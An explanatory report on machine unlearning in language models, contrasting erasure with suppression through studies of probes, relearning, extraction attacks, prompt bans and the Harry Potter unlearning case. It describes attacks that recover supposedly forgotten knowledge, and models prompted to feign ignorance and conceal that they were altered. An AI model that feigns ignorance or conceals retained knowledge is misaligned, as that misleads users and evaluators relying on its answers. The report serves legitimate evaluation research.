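# Whether suppressing names in a language model removes knowledge or only changes what it says

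## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns facts such as who wrote which book, where a politician grew up, or how a novel ends. Sometimes people want a fact removed. A private person may invoke the European Union's "right to be forgotten", a publisher may object to a copied novel, or the developer may not want the model to help anyone build a weapon. Retraining the model without the offending text is usually far too expensive, so researchers look for cheaper methods, known as *machine unlearning*. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on the subject published since 2021.

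Removing knowledge from a language model is harder than deleting a record from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can find a single training example among a model's parameters and delete it cleanly. If a model stops giving a name after an unlearning procedure, it may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact but no longer express it. Asking the model one question will not show which has happened.

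### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a few pages about an invented novelist, Edda Morvane, and her only novel, *The Tin Orchard*. In the novel, a surveyor comes home to a valley and finds that the villagers have moved every house ten metres north. A user asks the model who wrote *The Tin Orchard*.

The software cuts the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows as a running sum. At every token position the model keeps one long list of numbers, its activations, and each layer adds to that list. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions; a feed-forward block then responds to patterns in the list by adding further numbers to it. For layer ℓ:

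h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

After the last layer, a matrix turns the final list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

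Changing a single score at the end of this process can be enough to suppress a name. Suppose the first token of "Morvane" has a score of 6 and its two nearest rivals have 3 and 2. If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, that token has a probability of about 94%. Subtracting 5 from its score lowers the probability to 9%. The user now mostly gets the wrong novelist, although the computation in every layer below is unchanged.

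A model may therefore give a wrong answer because of a lowered score, because it never had the pages about Morvane, or because it is refusing, which can look just like ignorance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this kind of refusal works in the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that produces "I don't have enough information" is on by default, and a feature for well-known entities switches it off, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but not one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers forced the "known answer" feature on, the model stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. Presumably training could also do the reverse and leave the default circuit on for Edda Morvane, so that the model gives an honest-sounding "I don't know" even though it still has the fact.

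*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that even unmodified models often fail to recall facts that they can complete correctly when given the original context.

### Three standards for erasure

In this report, *erasure* is a change after which the model no longer holds the target knowledge, as measured by a stated test. *Suppression* makes the model express that knowledge less often while still holding it. *Refusal* is suppression in which the model declines or avoids the question. *Unlearning*, as most papers loosely use the word, is any procedure meant to make a trained model forget chosen material without retraining it from scratch, whether it erases the knowledge or only suppresses it.

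The phrase "by a stated test" carries most of the weight, because researchers use at least three tests and they disagree.

The classical one compares the altered model with a *retrained reference*, a model that developers train from scratch on everything except the material to forget. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, write it out. Let D be the training data, F the *forget set*, and R the *retain set*, meaning everything in D outside F. Training involves chance, so a training recipe yields a distribution over possible models, written L(Θ). Unlearning succeeds when

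Dist( L(Θ′), L(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the altered model, Θ_R is a model trained on R alone, Dist is a distance measure and τ is a tolerance. Researchers may measure the distance between the models' weights or between their behaviours, and the choice matters a great deal.

*TOFU* (2024), a test set about invented authors much like Morvane, makes the comparison affordable. It has 200 authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers first teach a model the whole set and then try to make it forget some of the authors. Since the authors never existed, the reference needs only a short training run on the others. The comparison rests on a *truth ratio*, which *TULIP* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, gives for a question q as

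R_truth = average over false answers ã of [ p(ã | q)^(1/|ã|) / p(â | q)^(1/|â|) ]

where â is a paraphrase of the right answer and |a| is the length of an answer, so that long answers suffer no penalty. A model that holds the fact has a low ratio. *Forget quality* is then the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which asks whether the ratios in the altered model and in the reference could come from the same distribution.

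*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. This standard is generous, because such a p-value means only that the test failed to detect a difference. The smallest TOFU task covers two authors and 40 questions, so the test could easily miss a fair-sized difference there.

Someone worried about disclosure may care more about what users can get out of the current model than about a hypothetical retrained one. By the prompt standard, knowledge is gone only if no prompt can bring it out. No model can meet that standard literally, because a user can type the answer into the question. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), reports a subtler version of the same problem. Some attacks adjust the input numbers instead of the words, and are strong enough to draw "forgotten" text from a model that never saw it. In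 that case the attack supplied the knowledge. A usable prompt standard therefore needs a definition of which prompts count.

Under the remaining standard, researchers train the altered model a little more and check whether the knowledge comes back. Any model will learn Korean from enough Korean text, so they need to compare the altered model with one that never knew Korean. If the altered model learns it much faster, the removal was incomplete.

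### How one model can pass and fail

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that separates matching a reference model from resisting further training. They trained a small, 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the measured divergence was close to zero. Its outputs then matched those of a retrained reference about as closely as anyone is likely to get.

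Over 500 steps of training on Korean text, the copy recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. Another copy, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, picked up Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two copies had almost identical outputs, so the sharp difference in how quickly they gained Korean must lie in the weights that the first one inherited. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with multiplication and division in place of Korean. These experiments tested broad skills in tiny models, which is very different from suppressing one novelist's name in a commercial system, but a single clear case is enough to show that matching outputs does not guarantee erasure.

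The prompt standard can also wrongly fail a model that was never trained on the material, which should count as erased if any model does. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained without a particular phone number may still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. They also show an image generator, CommonCanvas, whose makers kept copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of its training data. Personal photographs with Mickey Mouse in them remained, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces images of him.

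Numbers for text models come from *Nullify* (2026), which presents a method that steers a model's activations without retraining it. The experiment used about 11,200 prompts from six families of extraction attack and counted how often the output contained the exact answer. The original model leaked 39.1% of the time on average. The retrained reference and the steered model both came out at 9.5%, which looks like a perfect match until one breaks it down:

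| Type of prompt | Original | Retrained | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection (attacker supplies an opening) | 63.3% | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Few-shot (attacker supplies examples) | 38.8% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Fill-in-the-blank or multiple choice | 28.5% | 21.0% | 3.0% |
| Plain question (separate test) | 97.5% | 8.5% | 25.3% |

On plain questions, the steered model gives the right answer about three times as often as a model that never learned the material. On fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions, it gives the right answer far less often than the untrained model, which still gets a fifth of them right. The lower score is not a better result, because it suggests that the steering pushes the model away from the right answer, which is hard to do unless some trace of that answer remains in the model.

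### One author, six tests

An *evaluation surface* is a kind of test that can reveal knowledge. The obvious one for Edda Morvane is *naming*, in which we ask the model who wrote *The Tin Orchard* and search the reply for her name. The whole effect in the worked example above, where one score fell by 5, would show up on this surface and possibly on no other.

*Recognition* gives the model four novelists and asks it to pick one. The correct name only needs a higher probability than three alternatives, rather than the entire vocabulary, but a blind guess will be right a quarter of the time. *Structural expression* does not depend on the name. If the model is asked for a story about a surveyor and describes a valley where the houses have crept north, it has reproduced Morvane's plot, and a filter on the word "Morvane" will not detect it.

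To test *relational expression*, the tester asks about links between facts. One question reverses the direction by asking which novel Edda Morvane wrote. Another takes two steps, such as where the author of *The Tin Orchard* went to school, so the model has to use her identity without stating it.

Researchers can also test a model without relying on its replies, by training a *probe*, a small predictor that reads some piece of information from the model's activations. They train it on other authors and apply it to Morvane, since a probe that had seen the answer could repeat it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and defines the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the output probabilities or from a probe, so the two can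 be compared. If the probe ranks answers clearly better than any score based on outputs, the model holds *hidden knowledge*. Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge in all three unmodified models they tested.

The last test is the *relearning test*. The tester briefly trains the model on, say, two pages about Morvane's childhood that never mention the novel, then asks about the novel again. If the model now gives the title, it cannot have learned the title from those two pages.

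If a model does better than chance on any of these tests, that is good evidence that it still has the knowledge, provided that neither the prompt nor the probe supplied it. Failing one test is only weak evidence that the model would fail the others.

### Methods and test sets

Three methods recur in the literature. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the forget set less probable. Without a limit, it can ruin the whole model. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) compares each forgotten answer's probability with its probability in the original model and reduces the updates once it has fallen far enough. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the activations at a chosen layer, pushing those for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction and keeping those for other text near their old values.

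How well unlearning methods work depends on who is trying to recover the knowledge. In the benchmark study *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), NPO and methods related to gradient ascent generally held up better than RMU and refusal training when the researchers retrained models on the forgotten subject. None of these methods had been designed specifically to resist retraining.

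The usual test sets differ over whether they compare anything with a retrained model, as Yoon and colleagues stress:

| Test set | What the model should forget | Retrained reference? | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors, taught beforehand | Yes | Forget quality |
| MUSE | Real texts new to the model, taught beforehand | For privacy leakage only | Overlap with the original wording; whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data |
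| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | No | Accuracy on 3,668 four-option questions, where 25% is chance |
| RWKU | 200 famous real-world entities | No | Blanks, questions and adversarial prompts |

A low score on WMDP or RWKU therefore shows that the model's answers have changed, but not that the model resembles one that never learned the material. The same limitation applies when later papers use TOFU's questions without its reference model, as Yoon and colleagues found in two papers.

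### Intended removal, actual suppression

Ren and colleagues sort the methods by what their inventors intended. *Removal-intended* methods, mainly gradient ascent and its descendants, including NPO, are meant to eliminate the knowledge from the weights. *Suppression-intended* methods, which include RMU, refusal training, filters and prompts, are meant to control the output, even though the knowledge may stay in the weights. Ren and colleagues find no theory guaranteeing that the removal-intended methods remove knowledge, and no direct evidence that they do.

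Experiments on the TOFU benchmark point towards suppression. A model that fails on a full TOFU question after gradient ascent may correctly answer a fragment of the same question. In another experiment, researchers compared a model's activations for questions about authors it was meant to forget, authors it was meant to keep, and authors it had never been trained on. If the model had really forgotten the first group, its activations for that group should have resembled those for the authors it had never been trained on. Instead, they formed a cluster far from both other groups, and the cluster tended to be more distinct for methods that scored better at unlearning. Putting a question about a forgotten author next to a harmless question also spoiled the answer to the harmless one.

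Ren and colleagues interpret this as a trigger. The altered model detects the forbidden subject and then behaves as though ignorant of it, so it must keep enough information to detect the subject. This fits the formula for gradient ascent, which trains the model to give worse output only when certain text is in the prompt, but it is still an interpretation of experiments on a small synthetic data set. Even so, those who claim that a method removes knowledge now need evidence beyond the fact that it was designed to.

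Yoon and colleagues go further and want to stop calling most of these methods "unlearning". They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, judged against a retrained model. In their account, "unlearning" now covers lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling activations, overwriting facts, training refusals and filtering replies at run time, none of which has to resemble retraining. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, whereas Ren and colleagues, who classify methods by intention, do not.

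Their best argument concerns abilities that remain after the training examples seem to be gone. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning data without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. A model that refuses to discuss those problems would pass most current tests while keeping the general mathematical skill it gained from them. If the test were a comparison with a model retrained without the data, the leftover skill would count as a failure, unless the retrained model had it too. They add that other targets are vaguer than a forget set. An instruction to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the films.

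Yoon and colleagues also answer objections, with mixed success. When critics argue that controlling the output is what matters in practice, they reply that this is a legitimate goal but should have its own name. Another objection is that a model retrained without the forget set may still know the "forgotten" fact from some other source. They reply that a correctly unlearned model should then know it too, which is consistent but doesn't help anyone who wants the fact removed. The hardest objection is that full retraining is often impractical. Qiu and colleagues consider it generally infeasible for large language models, and outsiders rarely have the training data. Yoon and colleagues recommend using a substitute and saying so, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the model was trained on the forget set.

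The English-and-Korean experiment is a problem for any version of this standard based only on outputs, since the copied model would have passed. Yoon and colleagues also ask for recovery tests, with the retrained model given the same further training, and the copied model fails this combined test. Edda Morvane exists only in a few pages of text, so a researcher could run the full test for her in an afternoon. For a real novelist, with reviews, interviews and fan sites scattered across the training data, someone would first have to decide which pages are about her.

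## Naming failures when nothing has been removed

One way to check a forgetting test is to run it on a model whose weights nobody has changed. This takes less compute than retraining and works for both real and invented novelists. The model still has whatever knowledge it had before, so if it appears to have forgotten something, the test is measuring what the model says rather than what it knows. Unmodified models fail such tests surprisingly often, sometimes because a sentence in the prompt tells them to and sometimes without any such instruction.

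### Words that a model recognises but does not produce

People often can't recall a word they would recognise at once. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for something similar in language models. They collected 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked six open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families to name the word each one describes. The largest Qwen model had first reworded the definitions so that none matched the dictionary's text, and listed the synonyms that should also count as correct.

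Each model had 21 attempts at each word. One attempt always took the most probable token, and the other 20 sampled tokens according to the model's probabilities. A word counted as a failure only if no acceptable answer appeared in any of the 21. By this standard, the models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese items were harder by design, so the gap between the languages means little. Failing all 21 attempts does not prove that a model can never produce the word. A model with a one-in-ten chance of producing it on each random attempt would still miss it on all 20 about 12% of the time.

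The models then saw each definition with the same four answer choices in four different orders. A word counted as recognised if the model chose it in at least three of the orders, and as unrecognised if the model chose it in at most one. Among the words that the models had failed to name, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. In a wider check on fourteen models, recognised words were in the majority for every model.

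In one unusually clean case, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B a definition of the belief that a country should conduct its foreign relations on its own, without consulting others. The model answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. When given four options, it picked "unilateralism" regardless of their order. When told that the word begins with *u*, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 samples out of 20. It never produced the word in another 20 samples without the letter, or in 20 with a wrong letter.

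A model's "I don't know" is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. After the researchers rejected the answer "isolationism", they let the model report that it knew the word but could not retrieve it, and it replied that it did not know the word. Across the whole experiment, models claimed to have a word on the tip of their tongue about as often for words they failed to recognise as for words they recognised (an odds ratio of 1.06, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.50). What came before the question in the conversation mattered far more. In a fresh conversation, Llama-3.1-70B made this claim for 10 of the 1,503 English items. Right after a rejected answer, it made the claim for 78% of the words it had failed to name but recognised.

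### Why multiple choice is not enough

A model can get a four-option question right by working out which option fits the definition best, without having stored any link between the word and the definition. The 11.2-to-1 ratio therefore doesn't prove that the models had stored nearly all of these words.

Xia and colleagues measured how often models might find the right answer by elimination. They replaced the right answer among the options with a decoy, the wrong word that best fitted the definition. Four models chose the decoy for 28% to 41% of the items. When the right word was back among the options, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Elimination therefore clearly explains some of their correct answers, but not all of them.

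The ratio also depends heavily on how strict the test is. When the wrong options were three closely related words, it fell to 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. When a model also had to define the word correctly, it fell to 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese on the four models that took both tests. Under the strictest count, which treats any failed or ambiguous check as non-recognition, the ratio was still 1.7 to 1 in English but fell to 0.65 to 1 in Chinese, reversing the result there.

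### What a first letter brings back

The stronger evidence comes from a test with no options to choose from. After a model had failed 21 times, the researchers told it the word's first letter in English, or its first character in Chinese, and drew 20 more samples. They compared this with a *matched retry*, which repeated the original question for 20 samples without the hint. They needed the retry because they had selected words the model had failed on every time, and it was bound to get some of them right by luck in a second round.

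| What the model gets after 21 failures | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| The correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| A wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. A wrong letter lowered production below its level on the retry, so the improvement does not come from just any hint or from extra encouragement.

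Xia and colleagues tested whether the models were assembling a plausible word from the letter and the definition. They ran the same procedure with invented words and gave the models the first letters. The models produced the invented word in 0 of 1,600 English cases and 1 of 1,596 Chinese cases. The researchers also supplied the first letter of a decoy, a real word that was not the answer. The models sometimes produced the decoy, but on the same items they produced the true answer 2.0 to 2.9 times as often in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese.

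These controls rule out free invention, but the model could still be searching its vocabulary for any word that begins with *u* and fits the definition. The prompt specified a real word, so such a search would also avoid invented words. It would also favour the true answer over the decoy, because the true answer usually fits better. When the researchers compared answers and decoys that fitted equally well, the difference disappeared in Chinese. In English, the true answer still led by 29 points, but this estimate comes from only 44 items and has an interval from 8 to 48 points.

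This distinction may be minor for ordinary vocabulary, but it matters a lot for unlearning, because a model could lose the link between a description and a word, keep the word itself, and find it again by searching.

Another possible weakness is that some definitions were ambiguous, so some of the models' "failures" may have been reasonable answers. Three people checked the English failures by hand and judged by majority vote that only 330 of the 640 definitions fit a single word. The hint helped just as much on those 330, adding 50.5 points, which suggests that it does more than help the models choose between synonyms.

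The hint also worked on words that the models had failed to recognise. In English, the models produced 49% of these words with the hint, against 4% on a plain retry. There were only 159 such cases, counting each model separately, but they show that an untouched model can fail to name a word, fail to pick it from a list, and still produce it when given one letter.

### Ordinary words and proper names

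Xia and colleagues deliberately left out proper names because research on human memory has found that names behave differently from ordinary nouns. This limits what their results can show about a person or a book. The parts of "unilateralism" hint at its meaning, but nothing about a valley of creeping houses suggests the name "Morvane".

In one respect, that should make a first-letter test give clearer evidence for names. A model that had never read about Edda Morvane could not work out her surname from her plot and the letter M, so a correct answer would be good evidence of a stored link. However, a gain of 50 points on nouns does not establish that the hint would work as often for names.

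The closest evidence is discouraging but hard to interpret. The researchers ran the same procedure on 300 other facts: 120 world capitals, 90 two-digit multiplications and 90 chemical elements. When models recognised a fact but failed to produce it, giving them the first letter or digit helped them produce it in only 2% of cases, compared with 63% for English words. Each model failed on about 100 of the 300 facts. If most of those were multiplications, which seems likely, the result is almost no evidence about capitals, let alone novelists.

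### Telling a model not to mention something

The naming failures in the dictionary experiment were unintended, but a prompt can also produce them on purpose. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) is named after a classic finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear may find it harder to avoid thinking of it. Ramnauth and Scassellati gave Llama-3.1-8B writing tasks related to 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and added different instructions to the same task. For the white bear, the task was to describe an arctic environment.

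| Added instruction | Outputs naming the concept | Similarity to the concept | Outputs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| Include the white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
| Do not mention the white bear | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
| Do not mention or allude to a large white arctic mammal | 0% | 0.282 | 380 |
| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

The zero rates in the two banned conditions may be a result of filtering rather than the ban. The researchers excluded outputs that named the concept from their analysis of these conditions, and the last column shows that the two rows are short by 33 and 28 outputs. If all the missing outputs named the concept, the real rates would be 8.1% and 6.9%, not far below the 10.0% that the model produced with no instruction.

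Ramnauth and Scassellati report that the text also drifted towards the forbidden concept. For example, when they told the model not to mention self-harm, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. They scored each output's similarity in meaning to the concept. In matched comparisons, the ban raised similarity by 0.012 over no instruction, an effect size of 0.23 standard deviations. Telling the model to include the concept raised it by 0.120.

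The evidence for drift is weaker still when the baseline is the unrelated ban. Text written under "do not mention flowers" was closer to white bears than text written under "do not mention the white bear", by about the same 0.012. Part of that gap may come from the exclusions, since outputs that named the concept stayed in the flowers group. The exclusions could also have hidden some drift in the comparison with no instruction. Still, a small shift that changes direction with the baseline is weak evidence that text drifts toward a forbidden idea.

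### When the prompt supplies the concept

The differences in the probe results are much larger. The researchers trained a probe for each concept at every layer to give a score near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it is absent. At layer 1, the mean score across all tokens was 0.160 with no instruction, 0.792 under the ban, and 0.761 when the model had to include the concept. The difference between the ban and no instruction is 2.1 standard deviations.

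But an instruction not to mention a white bear contains the words "white bear". Even if a model's training data never mentioned Edda Morvane, a probe could find her name in the model's activations after it processed the prompt "do not mention Edda Morvane". Finding the name there would show that the model had processed the prompt, but would not show what it had learned in training.

The layer-by-layer scores support this reading. When Ramnauth and Scassellati probed only the tokens connected with the concept, the score at layer 0 was 0.802 both under the ban and when the model had to include the concept, compared with 0.219 with no instruction. Layer 0 appears to be the initial token lookup, before any attention block has run. The model has not processed the instruction at that point, so the probe can only be detecting the words.

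The indirect ban, which describes the concept without naming it, is meant to answer this objection. Averaged over layers, the Llama probes scored 0.553 under this ban, compared with 0.138 with no instruction and 0.772 with a direct request to include the concept. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B gave the same ordering. This is better evidence, but a description still supplies most of the concept. The gap between the indirect ban and no instruction was widest at layer 0 in Mistral and layer 1 in Llama, so related words such as "white" and "arctic" may account for much of it.

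Ramnauth and Scassellati call their evidence correlational, and they did not find the full white-bear effect, in which banning a concept would make it more prominent than asking for it to be included. To show that an unmodified model is leaving a learned fact out of its output, an experimenter would have to keep the answer out of the prompt. One could ask who wrote *The Tin Orchard*, forbid the model to give the author's name, and probe for "Morvane". The control would be a model that was not trained on the pages about her.

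### Where a ban takes effect

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, came closer to that design by using questions whose answer is the forbidden word. A typical prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids the word "Paris". The ban puts the answer in the prompt, but Rana also ran each question without the ban. The prompt then doesn't contain the answer, so the probability that the model gives "Paris", written P₀, reflects what it learned in training.

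Across 2,500 prompts and 40,000 samples from Qwen2.5-7B, the model broke the ban 5% of the time when P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more. Rana fitted the curve

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For an answer that the model is certain of, the formula gives about 45%. How well a ban works therefore depends partly on how strongly the model would have given the answer anyway. Individual prompts varied a great deal around the curve.

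Rana then converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until the last six of the 28 layers. When the ban succeeded, the probability climbed at first, peaked around layer 25 and then fell. For words with a high P₀, it ended at 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the ban. When the ban failed, the probability kept climbing.

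In another experiment, Rana copied activations from the run without the ban into the run with it. In cases where the ban had worked, copying late-layer activations raised the forbidden word's probability by as much as 0.38, while copying early-layer activations made no difference. The copied activations already contain the answer, so this shows where the ban acts but does not prove that the suppressed run still had the answer. Still, suppression this late in the model looks a lot like the lowered score in the Edda Morvane example.

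Telling a model not to mention a word can also make it more likely to output that word. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports this effect and traces it to a few attention heads in the middle layers. Rana found a milder version, in which the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model used the word anyway and 13% of those where it didn't. Most of the failures happened because the instruction was too weak.

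### When a prompt scores as well as fine-tuning

If a prompt can make a model hide a word, it may also make the model pass a test of unlearning. Thaker, Maurya and Smith (2024), in *I'm Not Familiar with the Name Harry Potter*, tried the simplest alternative to fine-tuning by asking the model to forget. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya et al., 2024), a longer version, gives the details. They prompted the model to answer questions about the Harry Potter books "as if you never knew about it" and not to tell anyone that it had unlearned anything.

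Thaker and colleagues used 300 questions from an earlier project that had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to forget the books, and GPT-4 graded each answer for familiarity from 0 to 5. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, the prompt cut the familiarity score by half, which was still worse than 20 steps of fine-tuning. Llama-2-13B with the prompt did better than the smaller model after those 20 steps. GPT-4 with the prompt had the best forgetting score in the experiment, ahead of even the fine-tuned Llama 2 models, although its weights had not changed. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons across models are not fair.

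In the sample answers, Llama-2-7B fairly obviously role-played ignorance. Asked about a potion that makes the drinker look like someone else, it replied that it wasn't sure it had heard of that, then correctly named Polyjuice Potion. The answers counted as successes often professed the same uncertainty, with stage directions for giggling and blinking, but left out the name. GPT-4 mostly replied that it had no information.

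Prompting also had side effects and did not always work well. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense unrelated to Harry Potter, the prompt lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 58% to 19%, while fine-tuning lowered it only to 56%. On questions about TOFU's invented authors, a one-line prompt did not change the model's answers. On the biology questions in WMDP, a prompt telling the model to answer dangerous questions incorrectly lowered accuracy from 64% to 49%, while RMU lowered it to 31%.

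Simple filters worked on TOFU where prompts had failed. A filter that blocked any answer containing a forgotten author's name caught 92% to 100% of the questions about those authors and wrongly blocked none of the others. It also made TOFU's truth ratio impossible to compute, because most of the paraphrased correct answers contain the author's name. The filter gives those answers a probability of zero, and the ratio then divides by zero.

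Later work routinely includes prompting as a comparison. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) includes a prompt telling the model that it knows "absolutely nothing" about the target. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to famous people and found that a simple prompting method performed relatively well, as did gradient ascent and NPO. Newer models seem to follow such instructions better. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that plain prompting on Llama-3.1-8B caught 71% to 72% of the TOFU questions about forgotten authors, whereas the one-line prompt of 2024 had caught none.

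If a model can reach a certain score through prompting alone, that score is not evidence of erasure, although a fine-tuned model with the same score may have lost the knowledge. Thaker and colleagues asked for measures that distinguish prompting from fine-tuning, and suggested examining the weights directly.

### The untouched model as a control

The simplest precaution is to run every forgetting test on the original model first. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that an unmodified Llama 3 model had answered correctly, so any later failure on that model would be new. Without a step like this, a developer who tested only naming on the English dictionary items might credit an unlearning method with failures that the original model already made on 15% to 29% of the words.

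The same care should apply to recovered answers. In English, when the researchers simply asked again for words that a model had missed 21 times, it produced them 11% of the time. An attack that recovers a tenth of an unlearned model's missing answers may therefore be no more effective than asking again.

A tester can also instruct the unmodified model to feign ignorance and run it through every test. Any test it passes is too weak to establish erasure. Adversarial prompts expose some of this pretence. When Yang and colleagues added such prompts, the share of forgotten-author questions that plain prompting caught fell from about 72% to 49%, and the share that prompting with worked examples caught fell from about 77% to 32%. But a method that filters questions before they reach the model caught 94% with or without the adversarial prompts. The model behind the filter knew every author, so withstanding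 such prompts does not prove that any knowledge has been removed.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an internal readout that still finds an answer when the model is prompted to hide it. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the same readout drops to the level for items the model never knew, even though a little fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. The readout can therefore miss knowledge that an unlearning method has left in the weights.

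## The model trained to forget Harry Potter

Further training might remove knowledge from a model's weights, which a prompt cannot do. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used it to make Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, forget J.K. Rowling's seven Harry Potter novels. Thaker and colleagues later compared this fine-tuned model with a prompt. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with the more than 184,000 that Meta used to train the original model.

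Eldan and Russinovich wrote that they "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". They put the altered model online and, in a blog post, asked readers to try to recover the erased knowledge. Several groups tried, so the model has now been through almost every kind of test that can distinguish erasure from suppression.

### Finding a generic next word

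Eldan and Russinovich got poor results from the obvious approach, gradient ascent, which here means penalising the model for correctly predicting the next word of the books. They give two reasons. When a character says "Hello. My name is Harry", a penalty on "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". And when the text reads "Harry Potter's two best friends are", a penalty on "Ron" eventually makes "Hermione" the most likely word, and that answer also comes from the books.

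They therefore looked to replace each word with the one a model would have predicted if it had never been trained on the books, which they call the *generic prediction*. No such model existed, so they first made the opposite by training Llama 2 for three more passes over the text of the books (2.1 million tokens) and synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about them (another million). The resulting *reinforced model* turns to Harry Potter at the slightest cue. For example, it continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, although nothing in the prompt mentions the books.

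If a token's score is higher in the reinforced model than in the original, the token probably has something to do with Harry Potter. The method subtracts a multiple of that increase:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each *v* is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so a token loses points only if its score went up. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5.

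The formula does not work well by itself. If the original model is already almost certain of "Ron" or "Hermione", more training on the books barely changes their scores. The reinforced model may also predict the plot better and favor "Hermione" where the original model favored "Ron". The formula then lowers the score for "Hermione" but not for "Ron", which makes "Ron" more likely than before.

The researchers used GPT-4 to build a dictionary by going through random passages, listing the expressions peculiar to the books, and suggesting an ordinary substitute for each. The dictionary covered about 1,500 of these expressions, called *anchored terms*. "Harry" became "Jon", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", and "Quidditch", the wizards' broomstick sport, became "Skyball". The original model then predicted each next word of the translated text as if the story were about someone called Jon.

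### One sentence through the procedure

Suppose the books contain the sentence "Harry went back to class, where he saw Ron", and we want a new label for the last word. The dictionary turns the opening into "Jon went back to class, where he saw", and the original model scores the possible next tokens. The reinforced model scores them too, but after the untranslated opening with "Harry" in it. The formula then combines the two lists, using the scores for the Jon version as v_baseline. Here is the calculation for three candidates, with invented scores:

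| Next token | Original model, "Jon" text | Reinforced model, "Harry" text | Increase | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 4.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | −21.0 |
| his | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| a | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Other hints in the passage may keep "Ron" in first place even after the name change, but the 25-point penalty drops it from that position, and the new label is "a". Fine-tuning then trains the original model to continue the untranslated opening, "Harry went back to class, where he saw", with "a" instead of "Ron".

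Eldan and Russinovich print a passage in which Hermione is clutching at Ron. The label for "Ron" is "her", for "Harry" it is "Jack", and for "wands" it is "gaze".

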